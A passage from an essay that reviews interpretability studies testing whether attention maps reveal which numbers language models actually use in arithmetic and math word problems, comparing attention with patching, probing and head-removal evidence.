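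- the size of the contribution weight, ignoring its sign

They scored each token by averaging each measure over all later positions. They then set the value vectors of the highest-scoring tokens to zero, layer by layer, and recorded the change in perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. In a second test they removed the lowest-scoring tokens instead. If a measure is good, perplexity should rise a lot in the first test and only a little in the second.

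On GSM8K, contribution weights did best in both tests, in all four models and at every removal rate. Raw attention did worst, and adding alignment brought the largest improvement. The methods ranked in largely the same order on web text. Llama-3.1-8B also maintained its accuracy on several question-answering tests at higher removal rates when contribution weights determined which tokens to keep.

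These results exclude sinks. Cunningham and Muça Cirone protected from removal every token whose vector was nearly parallel to that of the beginning marker (a cosine above 0.95). In a separate run without this protection, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately. They interpret this as a sign that attention wrongly ranks sinks as the most critical tokens. But their first test requires that removing the tokens a good measure ranks highest should make a model collapse, so by that standard attention had correctly identified the tokens whose removal did the most damage. Excluding sinks still makes sense for a question about numbers, which should compare only tokens with content. The conclusion that attention is the worst measure for ranking tokens applies only to that comparison.

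*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) considers a removal test valid only if training has prepared the model for the altered states. None of the four models was trained with some value vectors set to zero, so part of the rise in perplexity may come from the unfamiliar input. This problem affects all four measures, though not necessarily equally. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) says that the scale and density of a method's scores can also affect such tests. Removing the same fraction of tokens for every measure controls at least for scale.

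The tests also provide little evidence about numbers in particular, because perplexity averages over every token and most tokens in a word problem are words. A measure could do well by identifying the tokens that help a model predict "tickets" or "left". Testing how it ranks quantities would require scoring the numbers separately and checking the model's answers.

### A position that reads 409 and holds −8

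Even if a number has both a high attention weight and a high contribution weight, it isn't clear that the model took the number from that position. According to *On Identifiability in Transformers*, a position's own token usually remains the largest contributor to its hidden state but contributes less with each layer. A later step may use the information that other tokens added to that hidden state, rather than the number itself.

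Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, found a case of this. They gave the model 29 numbers separated by commas and had it predict the thirtieth. The first part of each sequence moves up and down by irregular steps. The second part starts from a different number and repeats those steps in the same order. No number occurs twice, so the model can't find the answer by copying. In one sequence, the relevant parts are:

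| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier numbers | 411 | 417 | 409 |
| Change from the number before | +7 | +6 | −8 |
| Last numbers | 444 | 450 | ? |
| Change from the number before | +7 | +6 | −8 |

The answer is 450 − 8 = 442. To find it, a model has to match the last change, +6, to its earlier occurrence, look up the change that came next, −8, and add that to 450.

Chowdhury and colleagues first trained linear probes on 4,500 sequences to predict the change from the hidden state at the position of the earlier number, here the 409. From about layer 7 onward, the probes explained more than 80% of the variation in new sequences, with a slight decline in later layers. Probes for the same change failed at the position of the last number, so the change was stored specifically at the earlier number's position.

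To find out whether the model uses the stored change, they also patched activations. They ran the model on a sequence of only 100s, where every change is zero. Then they replaced the hidden states at one position with those from a real sequence, from a chosen layer to the top. From the next layer up, they also copied the final comma's query vectors from the real sequence, so that the comma would attend to the same positions as it did there.

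If the position of the 409 supplies −8, the model should now answer 92. Across 100 sequences, patching this position from about layer 14 onward did sharply raise the probability of 100 plus the stored change. If the position had supplied the 409 itself, we would not expect the answer to move to 92.

An attention map would label this column "409". That label is partly right, because the answer does depend on the 409. If it were 410, the stored change would be −7 and the answer 443. But the answer depends just as much on the 417, and part of the 417's influence reaches the final step through the 409's position. Someone who read the map as a list of the values the model fetched would misunderstand how it calculated the answer.

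The study has limits. The model's average error over 10,000 sequences was 4.27, compared with about 5 for repeating the last number, because the changes range from −9 to 9. The model may have answered many sequences exactly and missed some by a lot, but the patching results come only from sequences it got exactly right. Copying the query vectors also directed the final comma's attention to the right position, so this experiment shows what that position supplies once the model attends to it.

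In another test, Chowdhury and colleagues swapped the keys at the 417 and the 409 but left their value vectors unchanged, which should redirect attention from one to the other. This made the answer based on +6 more probable and the correct answer less probable, but the correct answer was still the more probable of the two. Attention to the position therefore affected the result but did not fully determine it.

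It is not known whether the same thing happens in word problems, but there is reason for caution. Chen and colleagues took their map of Dave's problem from layer 13 of Llama3-8B. In Llama 3.1-8B, a later release of the same size, the probes could already recover changes between numbers well before that layer. By layer 13, the position of the 2 in "loses 2" might hold the 12 tickets that remain. A bright cell there could mean that the model took the 12 from that position for the step "12 − 10 = 2", even though the number 12 doesn't appear in the question.

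*State over Tokens* (2025) uses a thought experiment to show how far a number's written value could differ from the value a model uses. A model could add 10 to every intermediate result it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. The written numbers would look wrong to a person, but the model could still calculate correctly with them. This is an argument about what is possible and gives no evidence that models do it. Chowdhury and colleagues, however, observed the stored −8 in a model that nobody had trained for the task.

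### Nearly the same map without the numbers

If an attention map showed which values a model reads, replacing the values should change the map. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, ran a similar test on Google's PaLM-62B. Their prompts contained several worked examples followed by a new GSM8K problem. In one version, they replaced the numbers in the worked examples with Greek letters but kept the numbers in the new problem. In one example, Shawn's 5 toys became α toys, and 5 + 4 = 9 became α + λ = π.

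| Worked examples | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| With reasoning and numbers | 27.4% |
| With reasoning and Greek letters | 25.7% |
| With reasoning, numbers deleted | 12.0% |
| Without reasoning | 10.1% |

The difference between numbers and letters was not statistically significant, so something evidently had to fill those places, but not particular values. For each token in the worked examples, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh then took the highest attention weight it received from the new problem and its solution, and averaged the results. The heat maps for the two prompts looked almost identical, both in separate layers and on average. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh conclude that the model presumably reasons in a similar way with both prompts.

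A model that handled every relevant quantity correctly could still treat the 5 and the α alike, because Shawn's 5 toys have no bearing on the new problem. The result therefore doesn't show that the model ignores quantities. It would be much stronger evidence against premise 2 if the replaced numbers had been in the problem to be solved.

The comparison also relies on how the averaged heat maps look, and averaging can hide differences that matter. According to Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's agreement score, one prompt led to a right answer and the other to a wrong one on roughly a fifth of the problems, and the averages didn't show what caused those differences.

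The result does illustrate that an attention map can stay the same when the content of a position changes completely. A good solver should often behave this way. If Dave spends 7 tickets instead of 10, the last step should attend to the same place and retrieve a different number. The maps would then be nearly identical even though the correct answers differ. So the map can at best show where the model attended for the number of tickets spent, and the reader supplies the value from the text printed above the column.

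### What a value-aware map repairs

A defender of attention maps could accept these objections and replace attention weights with contribution weights. The result would still be a table of steps and numbers, built from values the model already computes. The new map would make sinks much less prominent, give less weight to numbers with short value vectors, and mark numbers that work against the output. Evidence from GSM8K suggests that it would also be a better guide to which tokens matter.

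But a contribution weight measures how much of the output comes from a position, not what the vector encodes. Suppose a head's vector is (3, 0.10) at Dave's 10 and would be (3, 0.07) if the number were 7. The first component marks the token as a count of tickets, and the second holds the amount. The two vectors have almost the same length and direction, so their contribution weights would be nearly equal, and both would come almost entirely from the first component. The cell would be bright even if nothing later in the model used the amount.

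Chowdhury and colleagues' results show the same limitation. They scored each position by combining the effect of patching a head with the length-weighted attention that the head gives to that position. The positions of the 409 and the 417 both ranked among the top five of the 59 in the sequence. The researchers could find the right positions with this score, but they needed the probes and the patching to establish that one of them held −8.

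Contribution weights can also make a decisive number look unimportant. In the two-token example at the start of this section, the number contributed 2% of the output but supplied all of the first component. If the subtraction in a later layer depended only on that component, the number would determine the answer. The weights compare each vector with the output of its own head or layer, and the parts of that output that matter later may not be the largest.

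Comparing two versions of a problem would better show whether a head reads the amount. If Dave spends 10 tickets in one version and 7 in the other, the change in the head's value vector at that position contains whatever the head takes from the amount. A map of these changes, scaled by the attention weights, would show no change for a head that detects only that the token is a number. But the map requires a second version of the problem, which can also be used to check directly whether the model's answer changes from 2 to 5.

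## Which layers and heads carry the numbers

A number can reach a later step only through attention. This is the main argument for premise 3, that a quantity receiving little attention was not used. Whether a faint column in an attention map shows that the number never reached the later step depends on how many heads move the number, which layers they are in and which positions they read.

### Moving the numbers and computing the result

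Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) provided the first detailed evidence in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*. They asked GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, questions such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" They ran the model on two questions that differed only in their numbers, and patched the output of one attention block or feedforward network from the first run into the second. Patching had large effects at the numbers, in the feedforward network of the first layer. The effects were also large at the last position of the question, in the attention blocks of layers 11 to 18 and the feedforward networks around layer 20.

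These effects don't reveal what each part contributes, because patching in either the two numbers or their sum would shift the answer towards that of the first question. To distinguish these cases, Stolfo and colleagues chose pairs of questions with the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching a part that holds only the result should change little, since its content would be much the same in both runs. Patching a part that carries the numbers would bring in numbers from the other question and disturb the calculation.

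They measured the effect of each patch with the formula that Stolfo, Jin and colleagues had used for changed numbers, here comparing the model's probabilities before and after the patch. If both questions have the same answer, with probability $p$ before the patch and $p^*$ after it, the formula simplifies to

$$\frac{(p^* - p)^2}{2\,p\,p^*}$$

The value is zero if the patch does not change the probability and positive if the patch raises or lowers it. For example, a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives a value of 0.25.

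With the result held fixed, the effect of the feedforward networks in layers 19 and 20 dropped sharply. The effect of the attention blocks kept much the same pattern across layers, peaking at layer 13. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that attention carries the numbers to the last position, where later feedforward networks compute the result. They found similar patterns in three other models with up to 7 billion parameters.

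The numbers in a sum do not always reach the last position in a recognisable form. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, studied sums in GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from 2022. After each attention block, they converted the hidden state at the last position into the token it would predict. The first number was the top prediction in at least one layer in 49% of sums, and the second was in 45%. Exactly one of the two numbers appeared this way in 64% of sums, which implies that both did in about 15% and neither did in about 21%.

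Addition requires both numbers, and the model was good at these sums. From this alone, Baeumel and colleagues infer that the missing number was present in a less explicit form that their method couldn't detect.

### Adding three numbers with two reading layers

GPT-J solved fewer than 10% of questions with three numbers, while Llama-3-8B solved 99.4% of sums of the form A + B + C without writing any steps. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) asked how much attention between positions Llama-3-8B needs to do this. They used numbers from 0 to 100 and restricted the model in three stages.

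First, they removed any information about the numbers that positions had exchanged in the first 15 layers, by replacing the hidden state at each position with its average over many sums that had the same token there but different numbers elsewhere. The state at a 42 still represented 42 as part of a three-number sum, but held no information about the other two numbers. The model still solved nearly all the sums, but performance collapsed when they extended the replacement to a sixteenth layer.

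In the second stage, they blocked attention between positions in the remaining layers, but still let the last position attend to the others. This made no difference either. In the third stage, they let the last position do this only in layers 15 and 16, counting from 0. The model still solved 99.5% of the sums it had solved without restrictions. Every position could always attend to the first token, the attention sink, because removing that link severely hurt the model's performance.

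Early layers still matter in this reduced model. When Mamidanna and colleagues let each position in those layers attend only to itself and the first token, instead of using averages, the model solved none of the problems. They suggest that the early layers identify the type of task, information that the averages preserve. The experiment therefore shows only that positions need not exchange the values of the numbers before layer 15.

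A restricted model could add in a way that the full model doesn't. To check this, Mamidanna and colleagues also blocked the last position's attention to the other tokens in the full model, one layer at a time, again sparing the first token. Blocking it in layer 15 caused a large drop on every kind of arithmetic they tried, and blocking it in layer 16 did so on all but two. The full model therefore depends on these layers too.

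Layers 15 and 16 contain 64 heads. Mamidanna and colleagues removed them from the reduced model one by one, each time choosing the head whose loss did the least damage:

| Heads left in layers 15 and 16 | Accuracy on A + B + C |
|---|---|
| 5 | 95.5% |
| 4 | 93.0% |
| 3 | 64.5% |
| 2 | 8.5% |
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 0 | 0.5% |

From the last position, one of the last three heads attends to the first number, one to the second and one to the third. Removing the head that attends to the second number lowers accuracy from 64.5% to 8.5%, as we would expect if the model could no longer read that number. The attention patterns in the full model look very similar.

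This is the best evidence that attention maps over numbers can show which quantities a model uses. High attention to a number marks a link the model needs to compute the sum, if it occurs in the right heads at the right position. But researchers have to find those heads first, which Mamidanna and colleagues did by removing parts of the model and checking its answers.

### How averaging hides a single head

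Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads, so if one head gives a number an attention weight of 0.9, that adds only about 0.0009 to the number's average over all heads. Suppose each of the other heads gives this number 0.002, while every head gives a second number 0.003 but none passes the second number's value on. The second number then has the higher average, 0.003 compared with about 0.0029.

| Heads in the average | Number that one head reads | Number that no head reads |
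|---|---|---|
| The one head | 0.9 | 0.003 |
| All 32 heads in its layer | 0.030 | 0.003 |
| All 1,024 heads | 0.0029 | 0.0030 |

These weights are invented, but they show how averaging over the whole model can make the unread number look slightly brighter than the one the answer depends on. Averaging over only the right layer would still show a tenfold difference.

Adding up the attention from a whole step, as Chen and colleagues do, then shrinks that tenfold difference. Suppose the step has 12 tokens, and the head reads the first number from only one of them. In the map of that head's layer, the sums are about 0.052 for the number it reads and 0.036 for the other, a ratio of less than 1.5. In the average over all heads, the sums are 0.025 and 0.036, so the unread number looks clearly brighter.

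The choice of layer matters too. Chen and colleagues' map of Dave's problem comes from layer 13 of Llama3-8B. Whether they count layers from 0 or 1, that layer comes before the two where the last position picks up the numbers in bare sums.

### From bare sums to word problems

Mamidanna and colleagues also gave the reduced model a short word problem: "John has A cookies. Jane has B cookies. Together they have". The full model solves 99.8% of these. Of the problems that the full model solves, the reduced model solves the following shares:

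| Prompt | Share still solved |
|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.5% |
| A + B | 85.4% |
| "The sum of A and B is" | 100% |
| John's and Jane's cookies | 0.5% |
| A short Python program that adds A and B | 0.1% |

The cookie problem needs only one addition, but the reduced model almost always fails. So we can't assume that results from bare arithmetic hold for word problems, even in the same model and with the same numbers.

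Mamidanna and colleagues attribute the failure to missing components for understanding language, but there may be a more specific reason. For bare sums, they computed the averages by changing only the numbers. If they did the same for the cookie problem, the averaged states would keep what the model had worked out from the wording, but positions such as "cookies" would lose the value of the number before them. The model may normally read the value from one of those positions, in which case a map with columns only for numbers would be faint even though the model used the numbers. Alternatively, the model may need to read other positions in more than two layers. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

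In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested separately whether models could form the right expression for a word problem and whether they could compute its value. In one problem, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The researchers asked models for the answer, the value of 12 × (50/60), the expression without its value, and the expression when letters replace the numbers. Without a chain of thought, models with 1 to 32 billion parameters made fewer errors in forming expressions than in computing them.

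A chain of thought mostly helped with computing. Averaged over four models, it raised accuracy in computing ready-made expressions by 58.7 percentage points, but accuracy in forming expressions by only 17.6 points with numbers and 6.7 with letters. The models also made many errors in forming expressions. With letters, Llama-3-8B got 45.7% right and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 got 76.8%. A wrong answer alone therefore doesn't show that a model left out a quantity, because the model may have formed the right expression and miscalculated.

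Cheng and colleagues then looked for the two skills inside Llama-3-8B, using simple word problems that the model answered in a single step. At the last position, information about the operation arrived in layers 13 and 14, the numbers arrived in layers 15 and 16, and feedforward networks began computing the result around layer 18. The numbers arrive in the same two layers in bare sums, but Cheng and colleagues did not establish which positions the numbers in the word problems come from.

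They confirmed the order by patching between two problems, one requiring 5 + 3 = 8 and the other 11 − 7 = 4. When they copied the hidden state at the last position from the first problem into the second at layer 13 or 14, the answer 18 became more probable, because the model was applying the first problem's addition to the second problem's numbers, 11 and 7. From layer 15 onward, the copied state also carried the numbers 5 and 3, and by layer 18 the answer was 8. A state from a problem with only letters, x − y, could also turn 5 + 3 into 5 − 3.

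Layer 13, which produced the map of Dave's problem, is therefore where Llama-3-8B starts to select an operation in problems like these. Attention in that layer might go to words like "together" or "lost" before the model uses the numbers. The comparison is rough because Cheng and colleagues studied answers without written steps and looked only at the last position, while the map covers every token of a written solution.

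### Reading the 12 instead of the 14

Once Llama3-8B has written "14 − 2 = 12", its last step can use the 12 without using the 14 or the 2 directly, though the answer still depends on both. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) tested whether models treat written results this way. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to write out long multiplications and to find the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers. They suggest that written results work like variables in a computer program, which store a value for later use.

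The trained model did about as well when the researchers reduced its solutions to numbers and symbols. They then replaced one intermediate value with a random one and let the model continue. In one example, the model was multiplying 8,493 by 7, which gives 59,451. When they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4, the model wrote 59,471, as a person following the altered working would.

The replacement worked less often for multiplication than for grids, and the most common reason was a shortcut. In 7,967 × 1,000, Zhu and colleagues changed a carried digit from 0 to 9. The next digit changed accordingly, but the partial product stayed at 7,967, so the model didn't use the carried digit it had written down for the result. Apparently, it copies a number when it multiplies by 1.

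These models had learned a fixed format for tasks they could barely do without written steps. On ordinary word problems, a model may go back to the question. Jia and Mu found that altering a written step seldom led Gemma-2-9B to a wrong answer on GSM8K. So in Dave's last step, a model that uses the stored 12 may attend only weakly to the 14, while one that checks its earlier work may attend to it strongly.

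A defender of premise 3 could respond that a quantity is unused only if its column is faint in every row. The 14 would then count as used, because the model has to read it for the step "14 − 2 = 12". This version of the premise accounts for stored results, but it still assumes that the model reads a number from the number's own position.

Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, tested where Qwen2.5-7B holds values in short two-step problems. The model first writes $b$, the sum or difference of two digits, and then uses it to calculate $a$. Merin replaced only the part of a hidden state that encodes a particular value with the corresponding part from another problem. Making this replacement at the written $b$ changed $a$ to match in 81% of cases. This fits the idea of stored variables, although Merin considers it close to guaranteed because the value is the token at that position. At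 the end of the equation that defines $b$, replacing a copy of one of the equation's two digits changed the $b$ that the model wrote six tokens later in 96% of cases. A later step can therefore use a copy, which an attention map with columns only for the original numbers could miss.

One reasonable method can miss such copies when another finds them easily. Merin made ten versions of each of many word problems, differing only in the last digit of one number, and tried to identify that digit from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. An ordinary probe, which sees one prompt at a time, was right 12% to 27% of the time in four models, compared with 10% for guessing. A probe that first subtracted what the ten versions had in common was right 79% to 88% of the time on average in three of the models, and more often in the fourth. In the fourth model, it could also identify a digit that appeared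 in an irrelevant sentence, so information about a number can reach the end of the prompt even when the model doesn't need it.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examines the same question in a model that carries out its intermediate reasoning in hidden vectors instead of words. The model's accuracy fell to 3.8% when the answer position could not attend to the intermediate positions, although it could still attend to the original inputs. Ordinary models also compute some intermediate results that never appear in the text. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) reports that the intermediate result of a longer calculation was the top prediction inside the model for 2,799 of 4,401 prompts. In every such case, the result first appeared after a feedforward network, so an attention map has no column for it.

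### A large effect with little attention

Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, directly compares attention and patching for numerical inputs. The model is a two-layer transformer with about 500,000 parameters, trained to classify elliptic curves, equations of the form $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$. It receives the first 128 terms of a sequence of numbers that number theorists associate with each curve and predicts whether the curve's rank is 0 or 1. The rank is the number of independent infinite families of rational solutions to the equation. The model is right about 99% of the time.

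For each of several inputs, the table compares the attention it gets from one head in the first layer with the effect of patching it. An effect of 1 would mean that patching that input alone changed the model's output for a rank-1 curve into its output for a rank-0 curve.

| Input | Patching effect | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Term 31 | 0.034 | below 0.01 |
| Term 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| Term 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
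| Term 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| Term 47 | 0.018 | below 0.01 |
| Term 11 | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

Term 31 has the largest effect of all 128 inputs but receives almost no attention from this head. Term 11 receives the most attention in the table and has hardly any effect. Someone who used this head's attention to find unused inputs would discard term 31.

Attention concentrated on terms whose index is a prime number, and those terms determine all the others. Konda concludes that attention correctly identifies the primes as a group but not the individual primes that matter most.

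This shows what can happen in language models but doesn't estimate how often it does. The attention figures come from one of the layer's four heads, and another head may attend to term 31. Each effect is also small because the model combines evidence from many terms. In Dave's problem, by contrast, the answer is wrong if the model leaves out any of the three numbers.

### Removing the heads that retrieve facts

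The most encouraging evidence for premise 3 comes from heads that copy information out of a long text. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence in a long unrelated document and asked the model about it. They counted a head as copying a token if the head attended most to that token in the hidden sentence while the model was writing it. A head's retrieval score is the share of the hidden sentence that it copies. Only about 3% to 6% of heads averaged above 0.1, and Wu and colleagues called these retrieval heads.

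Wu and colleagues then masked retrieval heads in Mistral-7B while it solved GSM8K problems with a chain of thought. Accuracy fell significantly, and the model missed important facts in the question and made up others. Masking hardly affected answers given without a chain of thought. They suggest that the model takes those answers from knowledge stored in its parameters, but it may also solve so few GSM8K problems without written steps that its accuracy could not fall much.

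They also examined cases where the unmasked model failed to find the hidden sentence. The retrieval heads attended mainly to the first token when the model invented an answer, and were active but attended to the wrong place when it gave the wrong part of the document. Low attention to a fact was therefore a reasonable sign that the model had missed it, at least in heads already known to retrieve facts.

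The masking result depends on the comparison with other heads, because removing almost any part of a model can damage it. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that removing a single head cut accuracy on GSM8K from 60.4% to 2.6% in one model and from 68.8% to 1.4% in a second. But in the second model, removing one of only three randomly chosen heads also lowered accuracy by 45.4 points. The paper draws no conclusion from the experiment, partly because the model may have lost the ability to write answers in the expected form.

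Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, studied the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on word problems from SVAMP. They patched the outputs of attention heads from runs with a chain of thought into runs without one. Patching a single head made no meaningful difference. Patching a selected set moved the model towards the predictions it makes with a chain of thought, while patching in random activations did not. Removing the selected heads made the model's answers less accurate, but it also disrupted several other functions, including keeping the worked example in the prompt apart from the problem to be solved, so the drop in accuracy may not come from missing numbers. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) found a more specific effect in counting tasks. Removing larger sets of retrieval heads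 during a chain of thought made models worse at finding the next item than removing random heads from the same layers did.

Later work suggests that the set of active retrieval heads changes from token to token. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded which heads copied from the hidden sentence at each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads copied at a time, but 238 of the 1,024 heads did so at some point. Masking the heads active at each token hurt performance far more than masking the same number of heads with the highest average scores. The active heads also changed in questions that require combining several facts, where Lin and colleagues used a looser definition of retrieval heads that doesn't require copying.

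Averaging would hide attention to a number less if several heads attended to it at once. If 13 heads each gave a number a weight of 0.9, they would raise the average over all 1,024 heads by about 0.011, well above the background of 0.002 or 0.003 in the earlier example. But a map made from a few heads chosen in advance could miss the ones that matter at a particular token.

Other heads can also take over. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, masked the heads with the highest retrieval scores in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on MATH-500, a set of harder math problems. The model's accuracy fell from 53% without masking to below 10% with more than 60 heads masked. With 40 heads masked, the model could still write coherent text, but it lost track of names, required formats and its own reasoning. In one case it chose D, then wrote that the right answer was not among the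 options, and finally gave a reworded B.

In Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B, retrieval is spread over more heads, and Ma and Okazaki think the remaining heads partly compensate for the masked ones. If so, a number could get little attention from the main retrieval heads in these models and still affect the answer through other heads.

A retrieval head's score also measures only whether the model copies a token into its text. For Dave's problem, low attention from these heads could help explain why a solution never mentions the 10, but not why GPT-2 Medium's solution states that Dave used 10 tickets and then leaves the 10 out of the subtraction.

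## Dropped conditions and numbers that should be ignored

According to premise 4, a value that attention carries into a step is used in that step's calculation. Dave's 10, which was never subtracted, is one counterexample. Chen and colleagues print a small model's wrong solution to each of three other problems, and all four failures differ somewhat from one another.

### Four wrong solutions

All four come from versions of GPT-2 Medium trained on Llama3-8B's solutions using different methods. DSS trains a model to write the solution and, as a separate task, to predict the answer. MMIloss adds a loss term that ties the two tasks together. The third method is MoLSAKI, which Chen and colleagues label D-SANK in this comparison, evidently an earlier name.

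| Problem | Training method | The model's last calculation | Correct calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave's tickets | DSS | 14 − 2 = 12 | 14 − 2 − 10 = 2 |
| Joseph's books | MMIloss | 9 + 18 = 27 | 9 × 2 − 2 = 16 |
| Red and green peaches | DSS | 6 + 90 = 96 | 6 + 16 = 22 |
| The two coaches | MoLSAKI | 63 − 112 = 19 | 112 − 27 = 85 |

In Dave's problem, the small model ends with the sentence "So, he had 14 - 2 = 12 tickets left". Llama3-8B's correct solution contains the same sentence as an intermediate step. The small model mentions the toys before this sentence instead of after it, and then stops. A map could show whether the sentence attended to the 10, but this step doesn't need the 10, so a faint cell there would fit both a correct step and a failure. The solutions diverge at the period, where one model stops and the other goes on. The map's row adds up attention from the whole sentence,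 so it would hardly show what the model attended to at that point.

Someone could test this by adding "After buying the toys, he had" to the small model's solution and letting it continue. If it writes 12 − 10 = 2, it can use the 10 but stopped too early. If it repeats the 12, the error probably comes from how it plans the calculation.

In one problem, Joseph had twice as many books as Sarah, who has 9, but lost 2 of them. Chen and colleagues attribute the model's wrong answer to overlooking the loss, but that explains only part of the error. If the model had only left out the loss, it would have answered 18. It also added Sarah's 9 books, giving 27. Subtracting the 2 lost books would still have given 25 instead of the correct 16.

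The map for this problem has no column for "twice", so its only column for a 2 in the question is the number of lost books. The small model writes "9 times 2". If that step attended strongly to the 2 in the question, the bright cell would suggest that the model had accounted for the loss, when it might only have copied the digit for the doubling. Changing the problem so that Joseph loses 5 books would settle this. The model would still write 9 × 2 if it took the doubling from "twice", but would write 9 × 5 if it copied the digit.

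In the peach problem, the small model's solution lists 6 red and 90 yellow peaches, then calculates the number of red and green ones as 6 + 90. An attention map for the last step could be accurate if it were bright at the 90 and faint at the 16, the number of green peaches. But the equation already shows which number the model used, and the map wouldn't explain why. Perhaps the model adds the first two numbers in any problem that asks for a total. Then it would give the right answer, 22, if the yellow peaches were moved to the end of the list.

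The MMIloss model solves the coaches' problem, but the MoLSAKI model doesn't. The MoLSAKI model gives the baseball coach's amount as (9 × 3) − (8 × 14), which equals −85, the right difference with the wrong sign. It then rewrites this as 8 × 14 − 9, which is 103, but gets 63. Its last subtraction gives 19 but should give −49. The model does rightly ignore the 2 in "2 sports coaches", so an attention map of this solution could highlight exactly the four numbers that matter. Under the strong form of the claim, such a map would count as evidence that the model used all four.

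### Telling the failures apart

These solutions fail in five ways, sometimes in more than one at a time. Reading the solution and applying the substitution test, which changes a number and checks the new answer, identifies most of these failures.

| Failure | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| The solution never mentions the fact | Joseph's 2 lost books | The fact is missing, and changing the number leaves the answer the same |
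| The solution mentions the fact but doesn't use it | Dave's 10 tickets | The number is in the text, but changing every copy leaves the answer the same |
| The number has the wrong role | Sarah's 9 books, added at the end | Changing the number changes the answer by the wrong amount |
| The model uses a distractor quantity | The 90 yellow peaches | Changing a number that shouldn't matter changes the answer |
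| The model miscalculates | 63 − 112 = 19 | A calculator gives a different result for the model's own expression |

If Sarah had 10 books instead of 9, for example, the correct answer would rise by 2, from 16 to 18. The small model's answer should rise by 3, from 27 to 30, because it counts her books three times instead of twice.

Substitution alone can't distinguish a fact that the solution never mentions from one that it mentions but doesn't use, because the answer stays the same in both cases. Reading the solution shows which happened. When the solution never mentions a fact, it's harder to tell whether the model failed to take it in or took it in and left it out. A map is most useful here, because the text contains no evidence either way. A faint column would suggest that the model didn't read the number, subject to all the doubts about premise 3, and probing the hidden states for the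 number would be a useful check. For the other four failures, the number is already in the model's text, which is more informative than the map.

### How often models ignore a condition

Chen and colleagues picked their examples to compare training methods, so the examples don't show how common each failure is. Researchers have long recognised these failures, and in 2023 they introduced two prompting methods to address them, Plan-and-Solve for missing steps and RCoT for overlooked conditions. But in their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) observe that work on math word problems concentrates on improving reasoning in general rather than investigating individual failures, which may help explain why detailed counts are scarce.

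Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, provide one. They ran Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on the 5,000 test problems of MATH, a collection that ranges from secondary school to early university level. They left out solutions that ran past a length limit and answers that were correct but written differently. That left 583 failures, which they sorted by hand into 21 classes. Some failures belong to several classes. Those closest to the question of numbers are:

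| Class of error | Failures |
|---|---|
| Incorrect numerical calculation | 61 |
| Ignoring a condition in the problem | 53 |
| Introducing a condition that isn't in the problem | 31 |
| Misinterpreting a condition | 27 |
| Giving a wrong final value after deriving the right one | 37 |

The model ignored a condition in about 9% of its failures, or roughly 1% of all the test problems. Miscalculation was only slightly more common. The largest class, with 77 failures, was applying a theorem where it doesn't fit. These proportions probably don't carry over to school word problems, where theorems rarely come up. The ignored-condition class also doesn't separate facts that a solution never mentions from facts it mentions but doesn't use.

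In one example, a friend has at least 200 eggs, and 1 egg is left over whether they go into boxes of 12 or boxes of 13. Both 157 (12 × 13 + 1) and 313 leave 1 over in each case, but only 313 meets the 200-egg minimum. The model answers 157. When it restates the problem at the start of its solution, it leaves out the minimum.

This condition also shows a limit of the substitution test. The 200 only rules out 157 and doesn't enter any sum or product in the solution. Raising it to 250 would leave the correct answer at 313, so a model that handled the condition perfectly wouldn't change its answer. The test shows whether the model uses the condition only if the new number allows or rules out a different possible answer, such as 150, which would allow 157.

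Yoshida and colleagues then wrote a prompt with five checks, including whether the model has extracted every condition. With this prompt, Llama-3.3-70B found 313. When told only to "pay particular attention", it still answered 157. On 4,300 problems, the five checks lowered the average number of wrong answers from 1,111 to 1,079 for Llama-3.3-70B and from 692 to 443 for Qwen3-32B.

Yoshida and colleagues did not classify the remaining errors, so we don't know whether the models ignored fewer conditions. In this second experiment, they also marked an answer wrong unless it matched the expected text exactly. Llama-3.3-70B's error rate was about 26% by this standard, compared with about 12% in the hand-checked analysis, so some of the improvement may come from how the models wrote their answers.

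### Adding numbers that the solution doesn't need

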